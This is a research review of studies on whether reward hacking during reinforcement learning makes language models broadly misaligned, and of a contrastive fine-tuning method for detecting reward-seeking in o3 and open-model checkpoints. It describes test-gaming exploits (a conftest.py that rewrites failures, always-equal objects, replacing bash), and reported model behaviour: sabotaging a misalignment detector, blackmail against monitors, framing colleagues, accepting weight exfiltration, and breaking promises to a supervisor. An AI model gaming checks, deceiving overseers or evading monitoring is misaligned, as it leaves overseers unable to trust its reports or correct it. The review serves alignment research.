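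OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests that misconduct spreads because a model trained on one kind of bad behavior also learns to act like a bad character. The researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened this pattern. Adding it to the original model made that model misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better.

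OpenAI also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning by rewarding its reasoning model o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing vulnerable code. But OpenAI rewarded these harmful answers intentionally, rather than through a mistake in the grader.

MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that cheated a grader meant to reward good work. They had told it about exploits through SDF or the prompt, and three of these recur in the later studies:

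- The program ends itself before the tests finish and returns the exit code for success.
- The program returns an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.
- The model adds a configuration file, `conftest.py`, that changes failed tests to passed ones in the report.

After training the model on Anthropic's real coding environments, they gave it six tests of misconduct.

| Test | What the model faces | Misaligned response |
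|---|---|---|
| Goals | A question about what its goals are | It states harmful goals |
| Betley questions | Open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world | It gives harmful or extreme answers |
| Alignment questions | Questions about oversight, autonomy and deception | Its reasoning shows hostility to oversight or a wish to deceive |
| Exfil Offer | A coded message offering to smuggle out its weights | It runs the command that accepts the offer |
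| Monitor Disruption | News that a system able to detect misalignment is about to start work | It tries to stop the system, for example by blackmail |
| Frame Colleague | A trading firm that will expand its AI programme if another manager breaks the rules | It invents a violation |

Misalignment rose when the model learned to hack. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that when the researchers asked the model to work on the code for their own study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Making half of the environments impossible to hack roughly halved the overall effect, but removing the hacking examples from the training data did not help.

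Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained when the model was tested as an agent. Permission to hack during training (inoculation prompting) reduced misalignment by 75–90% even though the model still hacked, so cheating alone can't be sufficient to cause the misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the model learned from pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

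Outsiders could not check this explanation on the original model because Anthropic had not released its weights, environments or post-training details.

### The UK institute's replication

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models and the same three exploits. The models were Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion). They used programming contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

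In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack with most values of the KL penalty. In the SDF setting, the prompt did not mention the exploits, and the models learned about them only from about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, while neither gpt-oss model did. A configuration mistake produced a third setting, in which models were trained on the documents and the prompt also described the exploits, and all four models learned to hack.

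The team had to fix the tests before measuring misalignment. The original grader for the Goals test counted "I do not have goals" as misaligned, though open models often say this to avoid the question. Another grader gave some helpful safety advice 17 points out of 100 because it mentioned firearms, and any score below 20 counted as misaligned. The team dropped the Goals test, and also Exfil Offer, because most of the open models couldn't decode its message. For the other four tests, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 flag only clear signs of evil intent, self-interested strategy, power-seeking, deception or deliberate harm. This strict standard avoids many false alarms but may miss milder misconduct, so the institute's rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

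The table gives the results for some of the most affected runs, in per cent.

| Setting and model | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, gpt-oss-20b | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Prompted, Olmo 7B | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2 | 18 | 4.3 |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7 | 27 | 6.4 |
| SDF, Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 | 6.3 |
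| SDF, Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |
| SDF, Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
| SDF, Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 | 10.0 |
| SDF and prompt, Olmo 7B, second run | 4.4 | 10.5 | 3 | 71 | 14.8 |

Each overall score equals the sum of the four test rates divided by six, so the two dropped tests apparently still count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise the highest score from 14.8% to 22.2% but wouldn't change the ranking of the runs.

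Frame Colleague matters more for interpreting the scores because it accounts for 65 of the 77 percentage points across the four tests in the first SDF run with Olmo 7B. That model often invented a violation by a colleague, but it gave a misaligned answer to only 2.5% of the Betley questions. Anthropic found misalignment in every kind of test it used, whereas the institute found it mainly in one or two.

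The institute also trained control models on the same problems with the exploits disabled. In the SDF setting, the Olmo 32B models that hacked were significantly more misaligned than their control. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 7B, even though its scores are higher, because its control model also became slightly more misaligned. In the combined setting, gpt-oss-120b became significantly less misaligned.

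Some of the misalignment came from the documents. Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b both scored higher on misalignment after SDF, before any reinforcement learning, while the two smaller models did not change significantly. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no rise, but only 1% of the documents in their mixture were about reward hacking, as Jose and Stastny point out. The institute did not mix in any ordinary text.

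It is also unclear how much hacking contributed in the prompted Olmo 7B runs, which scored about the same with and without a KL penalty. In reply to a reader, the institute confirmed that in its main set of prompted runs, Olmo 7B had not learned to hack without the penalty. If the score without the penalty comes from that run, hacking made almost no difference, but the score may come from a separate experiment, in which the model did learn to hack without the penalty.

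The inoculation results were just as hard to interpret. The institute trained Olmo 7B six times, each with a different addition to the prompt, from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack every time. It was most misaligned on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague after training with prompts that encouraged hacking, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But each prompt had only one run, most of the misalignment rates were low and the error bars were wide. When a reader asked what to conclude, the team agreed that it was hard to say much.

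The institute also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, the method that originally revealed emergent misalignment. The model's overall score rose by only about 4 percentage points. Since even that method has a small effect on this model in these tests, Anthropic's much stronger result would have been surprising here.

### Training without documents or hints

Anthropic and the institute both told their models about the exploits beforehand, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov left Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b to find the exploits themselves, and put the tasks in an order that encouraged this. They trained both models with reinforcement learning alone, without a KL penalty. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily.

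The environments were also more varied. Yudelson and Ivanov built one of them for variety, with different kinds of tests for different problems, and expected that no single trick would always work. The only thing the tests had in common was that each was a command that returned the exit code for success when the solution passed. gpt-oss eventually replaced `bash`, the program that ran these commands, with a dummy program that always reported success. More often, gpt-oss overwrote the tests or read the expected answers from a file, while Kimi mostly wrote the expected answers into its code. On tasks that asked for a compression program, one hack saved the uncompressed data in a file and returned a short string in its place.

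This hacking carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. Both trained models attempted hacks much more often than the originals in several test sets, including ImpossibleBench and an environment in which the model plays chess against a strong program. Another new task tested whether a model would speed up a calculation by taking more processors than it was allowed. As training on the other tasks continued, the model cheated more and more on this one too, mainly by doing the long calculations before the timing began, which the researchers had not expected.

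But the models often missed opportunities to exploit their tasks. In a maze task, they could access and exploit the file containing the reward function, but they rarely looked for it. The few times they found it, they exploited it successfully. In other tasks, they tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to obtain reward.

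The models showed almost no sign of broader misconduct. Both scored close to zero on all six of Anthropic's tests before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, including before training. The original and trained versions of gpt-oss also did not differ significantly on Petri, a program in which one AI model puts another through many scenarios and a judge scores the second model's conduct.

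Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to make the model misaligned on purpose. They reasoned that if permission to cheat protects a model, cheating against strict orders might make it worse. Partway through training they added prompts that forbade hacking, one of which called it "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The hacking rate fell briefly and then recovered. After about 50 steps, the model hacked slightly more on ImpossibleBench but otherwise behaved as before, and its reasoning never mentioned the prohibition.

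This counts against the idea that breaking a rule is enough to make a model see itself as bad. But the model already had a strong habit of hacking when the prohibition appeared, so it may have learned to ignore the new text. A better test would include the prohibition from the first step. The institute came close in its prompted setting, where it asked models from the start not to use the hacks, and some misalignment appeared in both Olmo models.

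### A stronger effect in Llama

Misalignment rose along with hacking in Jose and Stastny's replication with Llama-3.3-70B, which used only 103 coding problems and 24 training steps. As in ImpossibleBench, the model could pass the tests only by cheating. The system prompt contained hints about the exploits.

Inoculation prompting worked in this experiment. Models given permission to hack ended up about as misaligned as models that had never learned to hack. However, the effect it prevented was small. The overall score averages eight of Petri's ratings with the rates on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. Without Monitor Disruption, Llama's score rose from 0.265 before training to 0.298 after it learned to hack. Some of Petri's ratings cover anything disappointing or worth a second look, so these scores are not rates of serious misconduct, and even the original Llama scores well above zero.

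The effect was much larger in models first trained with SDF. Jose and Stastny had written about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, hoping this would work like inoculation. The resulting model approved of hacking when they questioned it, even under pressure to change its answer. But hacking raised its score from 0.298 to 0.432, about four times the increase in the ordinary Llama. Reinforcement learning with the exploits patched raised it only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from hacking.

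The difference between the two groups of hacking models is unlikely to be due to chance. On the full score, the four SDF runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the highest of the five ordinary runs. A permutation test, which counts how often randomly regrouping the nine runs would give a difference at least this large, gives *p* = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

Jose and Stastny left Monitor Disruption out of part of their analysis because SDF alone had raised the rate on that test from about 0 to about 0.9. They are not sure why SDF had this effect, and they note that critics consider the test's underlying scenario unrealistic. Several published scores depend heavily on Monitor Disruption or Frame Colleague, so a problem with either one could change the conclusions of more than one study.

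### Explanations for the disagreement

The studies differ in so many ways that no comparison between them isolates one cause. Some explanations nevertheless fit the evidence better than others.

The apparent conflict between the two studies comes largely from the Olmo models, which only the institute trained. Both studies trained gpt-oss-120b, and their results for it agree. The institute found a minimal increase in the prompted setting and a decrease in the combined one, and Yudelson and Ivanov found no change. Yudelson and Ivanov still doubt that their two models are simply immune, because both became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour, as Betley and colleagues had done.

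Both the institute and a commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggest that Claude has a more consistent character than open models. A model that behaves as the same assistant in every situation might carry what it learns about itself from coding into its other behavior. Golechha and colleagues note that many open models can't reliably state their own names. They propose giving open models character training before reinforcement learning, which would test the idea directly.

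Earlier safety training could explain the results. Before these experiments, Kimi and gpt-oss had been through extensive post-training, including reinforcement learning, while the Olmo models had only been through supervised stages. A finding by OpenAI also fits this explanation. When it rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, misalignment was stronger in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. But Llama-3.3-70B was also a finished assistant, and it still became somewhat misaligned. Another commenter suggests that what matters is whether the model was already a reasoning model, which fits both Llama and Olmo. However, o3-mini is a reasoning model and still became misaligned, so being one can't protect a model under every kind of reward.

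*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) offers a possible reason why a model could resist reinforcement learning but not SFT: if the model rarely gives harmful answers, reinforcement learning has few to strengthen, whereas SFT can train it on harmful answers from another source. The researchers trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on conversations in which some simulated users rewarded harmful or flattering answers.

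The protection is not reliable, however. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more when giving general advice (+0.81). Most standard safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would turn harmful. Because these experiments rewarded the harm directly and involved no coding, they show how safety training affects what a model learns, but not whether cheating spreads.

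Olmo 3 would allow a direct test, in which researchers run the institute's training on checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. If misalignment weakens with each stage, earlier training is a likely cause. The institute does not expect the later DPO stage to make much difference, but it has not tried this.

**Synthetic documents.** Anthropic used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) and found strong misalignment, the institute used it and found some, and Yudelson and Ivanov did not use it and found none. Jose and Stastny provide stronger evidence that SDF matters, because they kept the model and environment the same and found that SDF greatly increased the effect of hacking. In the institute's tests, Olmo 7B was more misaligned after SDF than in the prompted setting, but Olmo 32B scored about 6% in both. The institute's SDF and prompted runs also started from different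 checkpoints and used different training settings.

SDF isn't necessary for misalignment, since Anthropic, the institute and Jose and Stastny all saw some without it, although the prompts in those experiments described the hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov think that documents and prompts might both lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single recognisable trait, with whatever reputation it has in the model's training data. A model that discovers the hacks by itself may learn them only as ways to pass tests.

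A second experiment by Jose and Stastny supports the idea that such associations matter. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that models that hack their rewards tend to judge right and wrong by consequences alone. They then trained Llama on the documents and taught it to hack. Afterward, it justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often, whereas the documents alone or the hacking alone had little effect. Training documents about cheaters can therefore influence what else a model learns from cheating, and the results of a study that uses SDF may partly reflect the documents it used.

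How a model views its own cheating may also affect whether the cheating spreads to other misconduct. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) taught the same three exploits to four more open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. After training, they questioned one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with prompts that described the exploits. It still recognised the exploits as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Excusing its cheating like this might protect a model from broader misconduct, much as an inoculation prompt does. Researchers could test this by comparing the misconduct of models that admit to cheating with that of models that explain it away.

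The two groups make opposite predictions about how the number of exploits affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues think a model can memorise three exploits without changing in any deeper way, and that greater variety would force it to learn something more general and so cause more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used a greater variety of exploits and found less misalignment. They suggest that a model with a few exploits might come to see itself as a cheater, while a model with many may just learn a set of separate skills.

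Their result is evidence against the institute's prediction but only weakly supports their own, because they also changed the model family and left out the hints. They doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's, where misalignment was strong. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on 3 exploits and another on 13 or more. EleutherAI's djinn problems include enough types of exploit for this, if the model learns to hack with both sets.

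One of the weaker explanations is that Yudelson and Ivanov's models may have learned to associate cheating with programming. Nearly all their training tasks involved software, and the models hacked more often on software tasks than on others. But Anthropic, the institute, and Jose and Stastny trained only on code and still saw misconduct elsewhere. Hacking also increased on the non-coding parts of one of Yudelson and Ivanov's test sets.

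**Too little training.** Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and they discarded the end of gpt-oss's run because the model began to produce random text. They also penalised long answers slightly, which may have discouraged the models from exploring new tasks. They can't rule out that a longer or better-tuned run would have produced misalignment. But gpt-oss learned to hack thoroughly, and Jose and Stastny saw an effect after only 24 steps.

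More training steps on the same tasks might not increase misalignment. In Jose and Stastny's SDF runs, misalignment stopped rising once the model hacked in nearly every rollout. By then nearly all rollouts earned the same reward, which left GRPO little to reinforce. New tasks that the model can't yet hack would give it more to learn.

The evidence best supports a combination of earlier training and what the model has read or been told about hacking. Swapping models between the existing studies would be an efficient way to separate the two. If Olmo 32B became misaligned in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments without documents or hints, the model would be the more likely cause. If it did not, the lack of documents and hints would become a more likely explanation, though the greater variety of exploits could still be responsible. Yudelson and Ivanov have released their trained models but keep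 the environments private because they worry that a developer might accidentally include the environments in ordinary training. Other researchers can request access.

### Misconduct that the tests could miss

A score near zero may also mean that the tests didn't resemble the training closely enough. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

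The answers were as broadly harmful as those in the original work on emergent misalignment, but they appeared only when part of the prompt resembled the training data. Further training on 10,000 good conversations also reduced the standard score to zero, but such prompts still triggered misconduct.

Yudelson and Ivanov's models could have a similar hidden tendency, as a commenter on their post suggested. Researchers could test this by asking the Betley questions under the system prompt from training, or by placing the opportunity for misconduct inside a coding task. They would need to run the same tests on a control model that had never learned to hack, since an unusual prompt can change any model's answers.

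Inoculation prompting needs the same check. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, it prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment could return when the model saw the inoculation prompt or a similar one, including some with the opposite meaning. After GPT-4.1 had learned to give false answers under such a prompt, repeating the prompt made 21.8% of its answers misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.7% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so the prompt may bring back less misalignment there, but their experiments used only SFT.

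Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned Olmo 32B model that it was being evaluated, its misalignment score fell more than when they told it to act ethically. In one test, every answer whose reasoning mentioned being evaluated was aligned. The team tried this on only two models with small samples, so it isn't confident in the effect.

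The published studies may also overstate how often reward hacking leads to emergent misalignment. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post writes that several groups tried to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack, some of them before Anthropic's paper, and did not publish because the attempts failed. The commenter does not name the groups or models or give a number. Unpublished failures would not undermine the controlled comparisons, though, because those compared hacking models with controls from the same study.

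## Testing whether the model's goal has changed

When a model's hack rate rises from near zero to 90%, researchers know that its behavior on the training tasks has changed, but not yet whether its goal has. To find out, they have to put the model in situations where different goals would lead to different choices.

### Three explanations for the same curve

Suppose a model learns to overwrite the tests in nearly every coding rollout. It may have learned a set of tricks that it uses whenever a task looks familiar. It may have learned to make coding tasks pass by any means, without any effect on its other work. Or it may have a general aim of pleasing whatever grades it. GRPO reinforces the same rollouts in each case, so the training curves can be identical, and the differences appear only on new tasks.

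| What the model learned | New coding task, old tricks blocked | Non-coding task with a visible score | It comes to believe that graders reward a certain style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of tricks | Tries them, then works honestly or gives up | Behaves as before training | Ignores the belief |
| A habit confined to coding | Looks for another way to pass | Behaves as before training | Adopts the style in code only |
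| A general aim of pleasing the grader | Looks for another way to pass | Looks for a way to raise the score | Adopts the style wherever it expects a grader |

These predictions assume that the model is capable enough to pursue its goal. A weak model whose goal is to satisfy its grader may fail to find a new loophole, and so look like a model that has learned only a few tricks. This makes uneven results hard to interpret. For example, Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked some unfamiliar tasks but missed easy opportunities in others.

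Researchers disagree about whether current models seek reward. A contributor to the AI Alignment Forum discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* thinks that o3 wants to "solve the task" only in certain coding contexts and would not tamper with its own reward signal if it could. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, argues that models now generally seek reward. He cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which their training had surely never rewarded. That is hard to explain as a memorised trick, but a model that wanted to finish its task by any means might have done the same without thinking about a grader.

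A low hack rate can mislead too, because a reward-seeking model also works honestly when it expects to be caught cheating. Meinke warns that such a model would stop behaving well if it expected no grader, or a grader it could fool.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

The simplest test would be to state in the prompt what the grader rewards and see whether the model complies, but capable models often recognise this as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it, GPT-5.5 took the contrast between grader and user as a sign that it was being evaluated, and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

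In July 2026 they published a method that keeps the grader out of the prompt. It uses SDF, or training on invented articles, to change what the model believes about its grader. They call it contrastive SDF, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers pick a harmless choice that comes up in most Python programs, such as building a list in a single expression (a comprehension) or with an explicit loop.
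2. They generate documents about a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second set in which the preferences are reversed.
3. They train one copy of the same checkpoint on each set.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one writes comprehensions.

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only users' preferences would have a negative gap, and a model that followed neither the users' nor the grader's preferences would have a gap near zero.

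The method includes a second authority because an earlier version failed. Højmark and colleagues first taught models about one authority at a time, and the models guessed that the others would agree. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wanted to please users could follow a grader's preference because it assumed users shared it. Stating that users want the opposite removes that explanation.

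The documents describe what each authority prefers but not how AI models respond, since a model could otherwise just imitate the models it had read about. Each preference has about 4,600 documents, including invented training manuals, style guides and meeting transcripts. Each copy trains on two preferences, which makes about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. The researchers used three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They included EU law as a control because models have little reason to think about it while programming.

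A gap in percentage points can hide an effect when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. The main results therefore use log-odds. If $R_1$ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it and $R_2$ the rate when the grader prefers the opposite, the gap is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

To check that the method could identify a known aim, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified all three aims correctly. The copy trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues' explanation is that this copy had learned its role less thoroughly than the others and started from a model that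 already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but the method can still be wrong about whom a model most tries to please. Comparing two versions of one model is safer, and that comparison correctly showed that the copy had moved towards users.

### What changed during o3's training

OpenAI provided four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was part of o3's development. The run trained only capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, 144 in all, covering every combination of style, pair of authorities and direction.

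They also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other set these roles are reversed. Each copy then had a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
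|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The gap between the rates with and without this belief grew by 62 percentage points from the early checkpoint to the late one. Each rate comes from around 300 attempts, so sampling error could account for only about 9 of those points.

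The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Documents saying the opposite had a large effect, and it then kept the promise in 91% of attempts. This suggests that the late checkpoint already assumed that finishing the task was what counted. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break the promise less often, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

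In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader will run unit tests, and decides to make the promise and then break it. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was. The difference between the checkpoints also appeared in a second scenario, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a regulatory report.

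In the style experiments, the average gap over 14 sets of coding tasks grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three comparisons that involved the grader. The estimated probability of a real increase was close to 100% in each. In the comparisons without the grader, it was 62% for users against leadership, 84% for leadership against EU law and 98% for users against EU law. The late checkpoint may therefore respond slightly more to authorities in general, but these changes were much smaller than those in the comparisons with the grader.

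The certainty of the increase varied by task. It was almost certain on short Python exercises, but on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, its probability was only 60–81%, depending on the opposing authority. On coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew. The evidence that o3 became more reward-seeking is therefore weaker for ordinary agentic programming than the average suggests.

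Better memory is the most serious alternative explanation. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often while it worked. Among the longest chains of thought on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. A model that recalls the grader's preference more often will follow it more often, even if its goal has not changed. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, which is reassuring. However, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, so the result rests on a small and unusual sample.

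The claim that the model sided with the grader against its developers has a related problem. On the four task sets where the researchers counted mentions of preferences, the reasoning often referred to the grader's preference but almost never to anyone else's. In many rollouts, the model may have followed the grader because it did not consider any other preference. That still counts as reward-seeking under their definition, but it differs from knowing what the developers want and choosing to ignore it. The honesty test provides better evidence of deliberate choice, at least in the transcripts where the model recalls both preferences.

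These checkpoints also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noticed that the released model scored lower than both an early and a late checkpoint, and suggested that later safety training explained this. An OpenAI post quoted in the same discussion reports that reasoning about the reward process also increased during further capabilities training of models that had already received safety training. If safety training lowers reward-seeking, further reinforcement learning might bring it back.

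### Models that had learned to hack

Højmark and colleagues then tested whether training a model to hack makes it more sensitive to its grader. They used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained with RLVR on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by changing the test files. The test was independent in one respect, because the researchers had not trained the models they measured.

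The two models may come from Yudelson and Ivanov's project, which used the same starting models and had a mentor from Redwood. The paper doesn't say so, and refers only to a forthcoming Redwood publication.

| Average gap towards the grader, comprehensions or loops | Original model | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

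The averages cover the grader's three opponents on short Python exercises. Redwood's impression had been that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi and that gpt-oss-120b reasoned about reward more explicitly, which fits the difference in size.

gpt-oss-120b adopted whichever style it believed the grader would reward, which is hard to explain if it had learned only a set of tricks. Its training presumably gave it no reason to prefer comprehensions, and the documents never mentioned the exploits it had used. But all the tasks involved writing Python, so a habit confined to coding would explain the result as well as a general aim would.

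Even if these are Yudelson and Ivanov's models, the two sets of findings are compatible. The model learned from the documents what its grader preferred, and adopting the style had no downside. In Yudelson and Ivanov's tests, the model had to find out how an unfamiliar task was scored and then work out an exploit. A model could be strongly inclined to satisfy a grader whose preferences it knows, yet be poor at discovering those preferences or make little effort to do so.

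The comparison lacks a control model trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. If such a model's gap also rose to around 86 points, cheating would not explain the increase.

### Ways the measurement can fail

A model may learn a belief without using it. All the o3 checkpoints answered direct questions about the grader's preference almost perfectly, but their reasoning during a task often did not mention that preference. On the promise-breaking task, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote the kind of error handling that some documents recommended, whichever authority recommended it, and only about 1% of its chains of thought mentioned the relevant claims. The near-zero difference between authorities is therefore not evidence about whom Kimi aims to please.

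A model's goal can also affect what it recalls. The copy of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership stated EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time when it had learned both that preference and the leadership's. Some of its wrong answers recalled both preferences, then chose the one that would please the leadership. When the researchers trained the same copy on the EU documents alone, it answered correctly every time. A low recall score therefore doesn't always mean that the training failed.

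The documents can change more than the intended belief. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to edit test files, but after SDF it did so in only 2% of attempts on a hackable coding task, no more often than the original model after the same treatment. It still passed an impossible test more often than the original (39% against 16%), by writing a special case into its solution, so some tendency to cheat had survived in a different form. Researchers who test a model trained on millions of words about graders have to assume that this training did not change its aims. Comparing the model before and after SDF on a wide range of unrelated prompts would help to check this assumption, but Højmark and colleagues did not make that comparison.

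Chance differences between training runs seem to be a smaller problem. Five repeats of one condition on gpt-oss-20b, each with a different random selection of documents, produced rates between 82% and 86%. But any two selections shared more than four fifths of their documents, and the repeats used an earlier version of the procedure, so the true variation is probably larger.

A model might also realise that the documents are invented. The researchers used AI graders to scan about 80,000 answers for signs of this, then read the highest-scoring cases. They found only one answer, from a hacking model, which suggested that the information about grading might be a "red herring", although a model could be suspicious without writing it down. Later models may be better at recognising such documents, which would make the method less useful for them.

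Finally, the method can only compare the authorities that researchers name. A model that favours the grader over users may give even more weight to something that no document mentions. OpenAI notes that a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Both motives would produce the same gap while the model expects to be graded, but they could lead to very different behaviour once approval no longer serves the other objective.

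### An attempt to find the effect in Olmo 3

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the o3 comparison without access to its checkpoints. Olmo 3 is the obvious substitute because Ai2 has published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. During ARENA 9.0, a training course for AI safety researchers, vigji applied contrastive SDF to these checkpoints and did not find the rise in sensitivity to the grader (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The post was published on December 4, 2026, with the code, documents, trained adapters and all the test outputs.

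The result is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that any reinforcement learning with a grader makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues give a general reason to expect that effect, since tracking the grader is a good strategy under almost any reward. But they also expect it to grow with the amount of training, and Olmo's RLVR stage was almost certainly much smaller than o3's. With less reinforcement learning and less ability to reason about its own situation, Olmo may not have reached the point where the effect becomes visible.

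Small projects can also miss moderate effects. Suppose a study measures a rate for each of two beliefs at two checkpoints, and all four rates are near 50%. With 300 answers per rate, the margin of error on the change in the gap between the two beliefs' rates is about 11 points. With 100 answers per rate, it is about 20. Either study would detect a rise like the one in gpt-oss-120b, but the smaller one could easily miss an effect the size of Kimi's, which was 13 points. These margins don't include variation between training runs.

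The greater difficulty is that Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the setup was poor. Asking Olmo directly about the grader's preference would not settle this, because a model can answer such questions correctly and still not use the information.

A positive control would be more convincing. Researchers could use the same documents and tasks on gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and which had a 33-point gap before any extra training. If the procedure detected that gap but no increase in Olmo, a faulty procedure would be a less likely explanation for the Olmo result. An even better control would be a copy of Olmo fine-tuned to please its grader, to confirm that the test detects the change. Because vigji published the outputs, other researchers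 can already check how often Olmo's reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences. If it rarely did, the null result is weak evidence about Olmo's aims.

### Other ways to follow a model's aims through training

Very little other work has tried to measure changes in an open model's goal across its reinforcement learning checkpoints. Most studies that use such checkpoints track the model's behaviour. For example, Golechha and colleagues plotted the hack rate and the misalignment rate of Olmo 7B at successive training steps. If the two rates rise together, this can show that cheating and other misconduct developed at the same time, but a model could do both without a single goal causing them.

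*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* comes closer. It tracks how often the model writes that it may be taking a test, from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to RLVR. The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute prompted this work when they found that such remarks were about twice as common in Olmo 3.1 Think 32B as in Olmo 3 Think 32B. The only difference between the two models is that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR.

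A model has to recognise that it is being assessed before it can adjust its behaviour to the assessor, so longer RLVR may have given Olmo one of the preconditions for reward-seeking. This doesn't show that pleasing the assessor is Olmo's goal. Contrastive SDF on both models would test whether it is, since they differ in very little besides the length of their RLVR. Testing one coding style with three opponents for the grader would take six fine-tuned copies of each model, or about 250 million training tokens in total.

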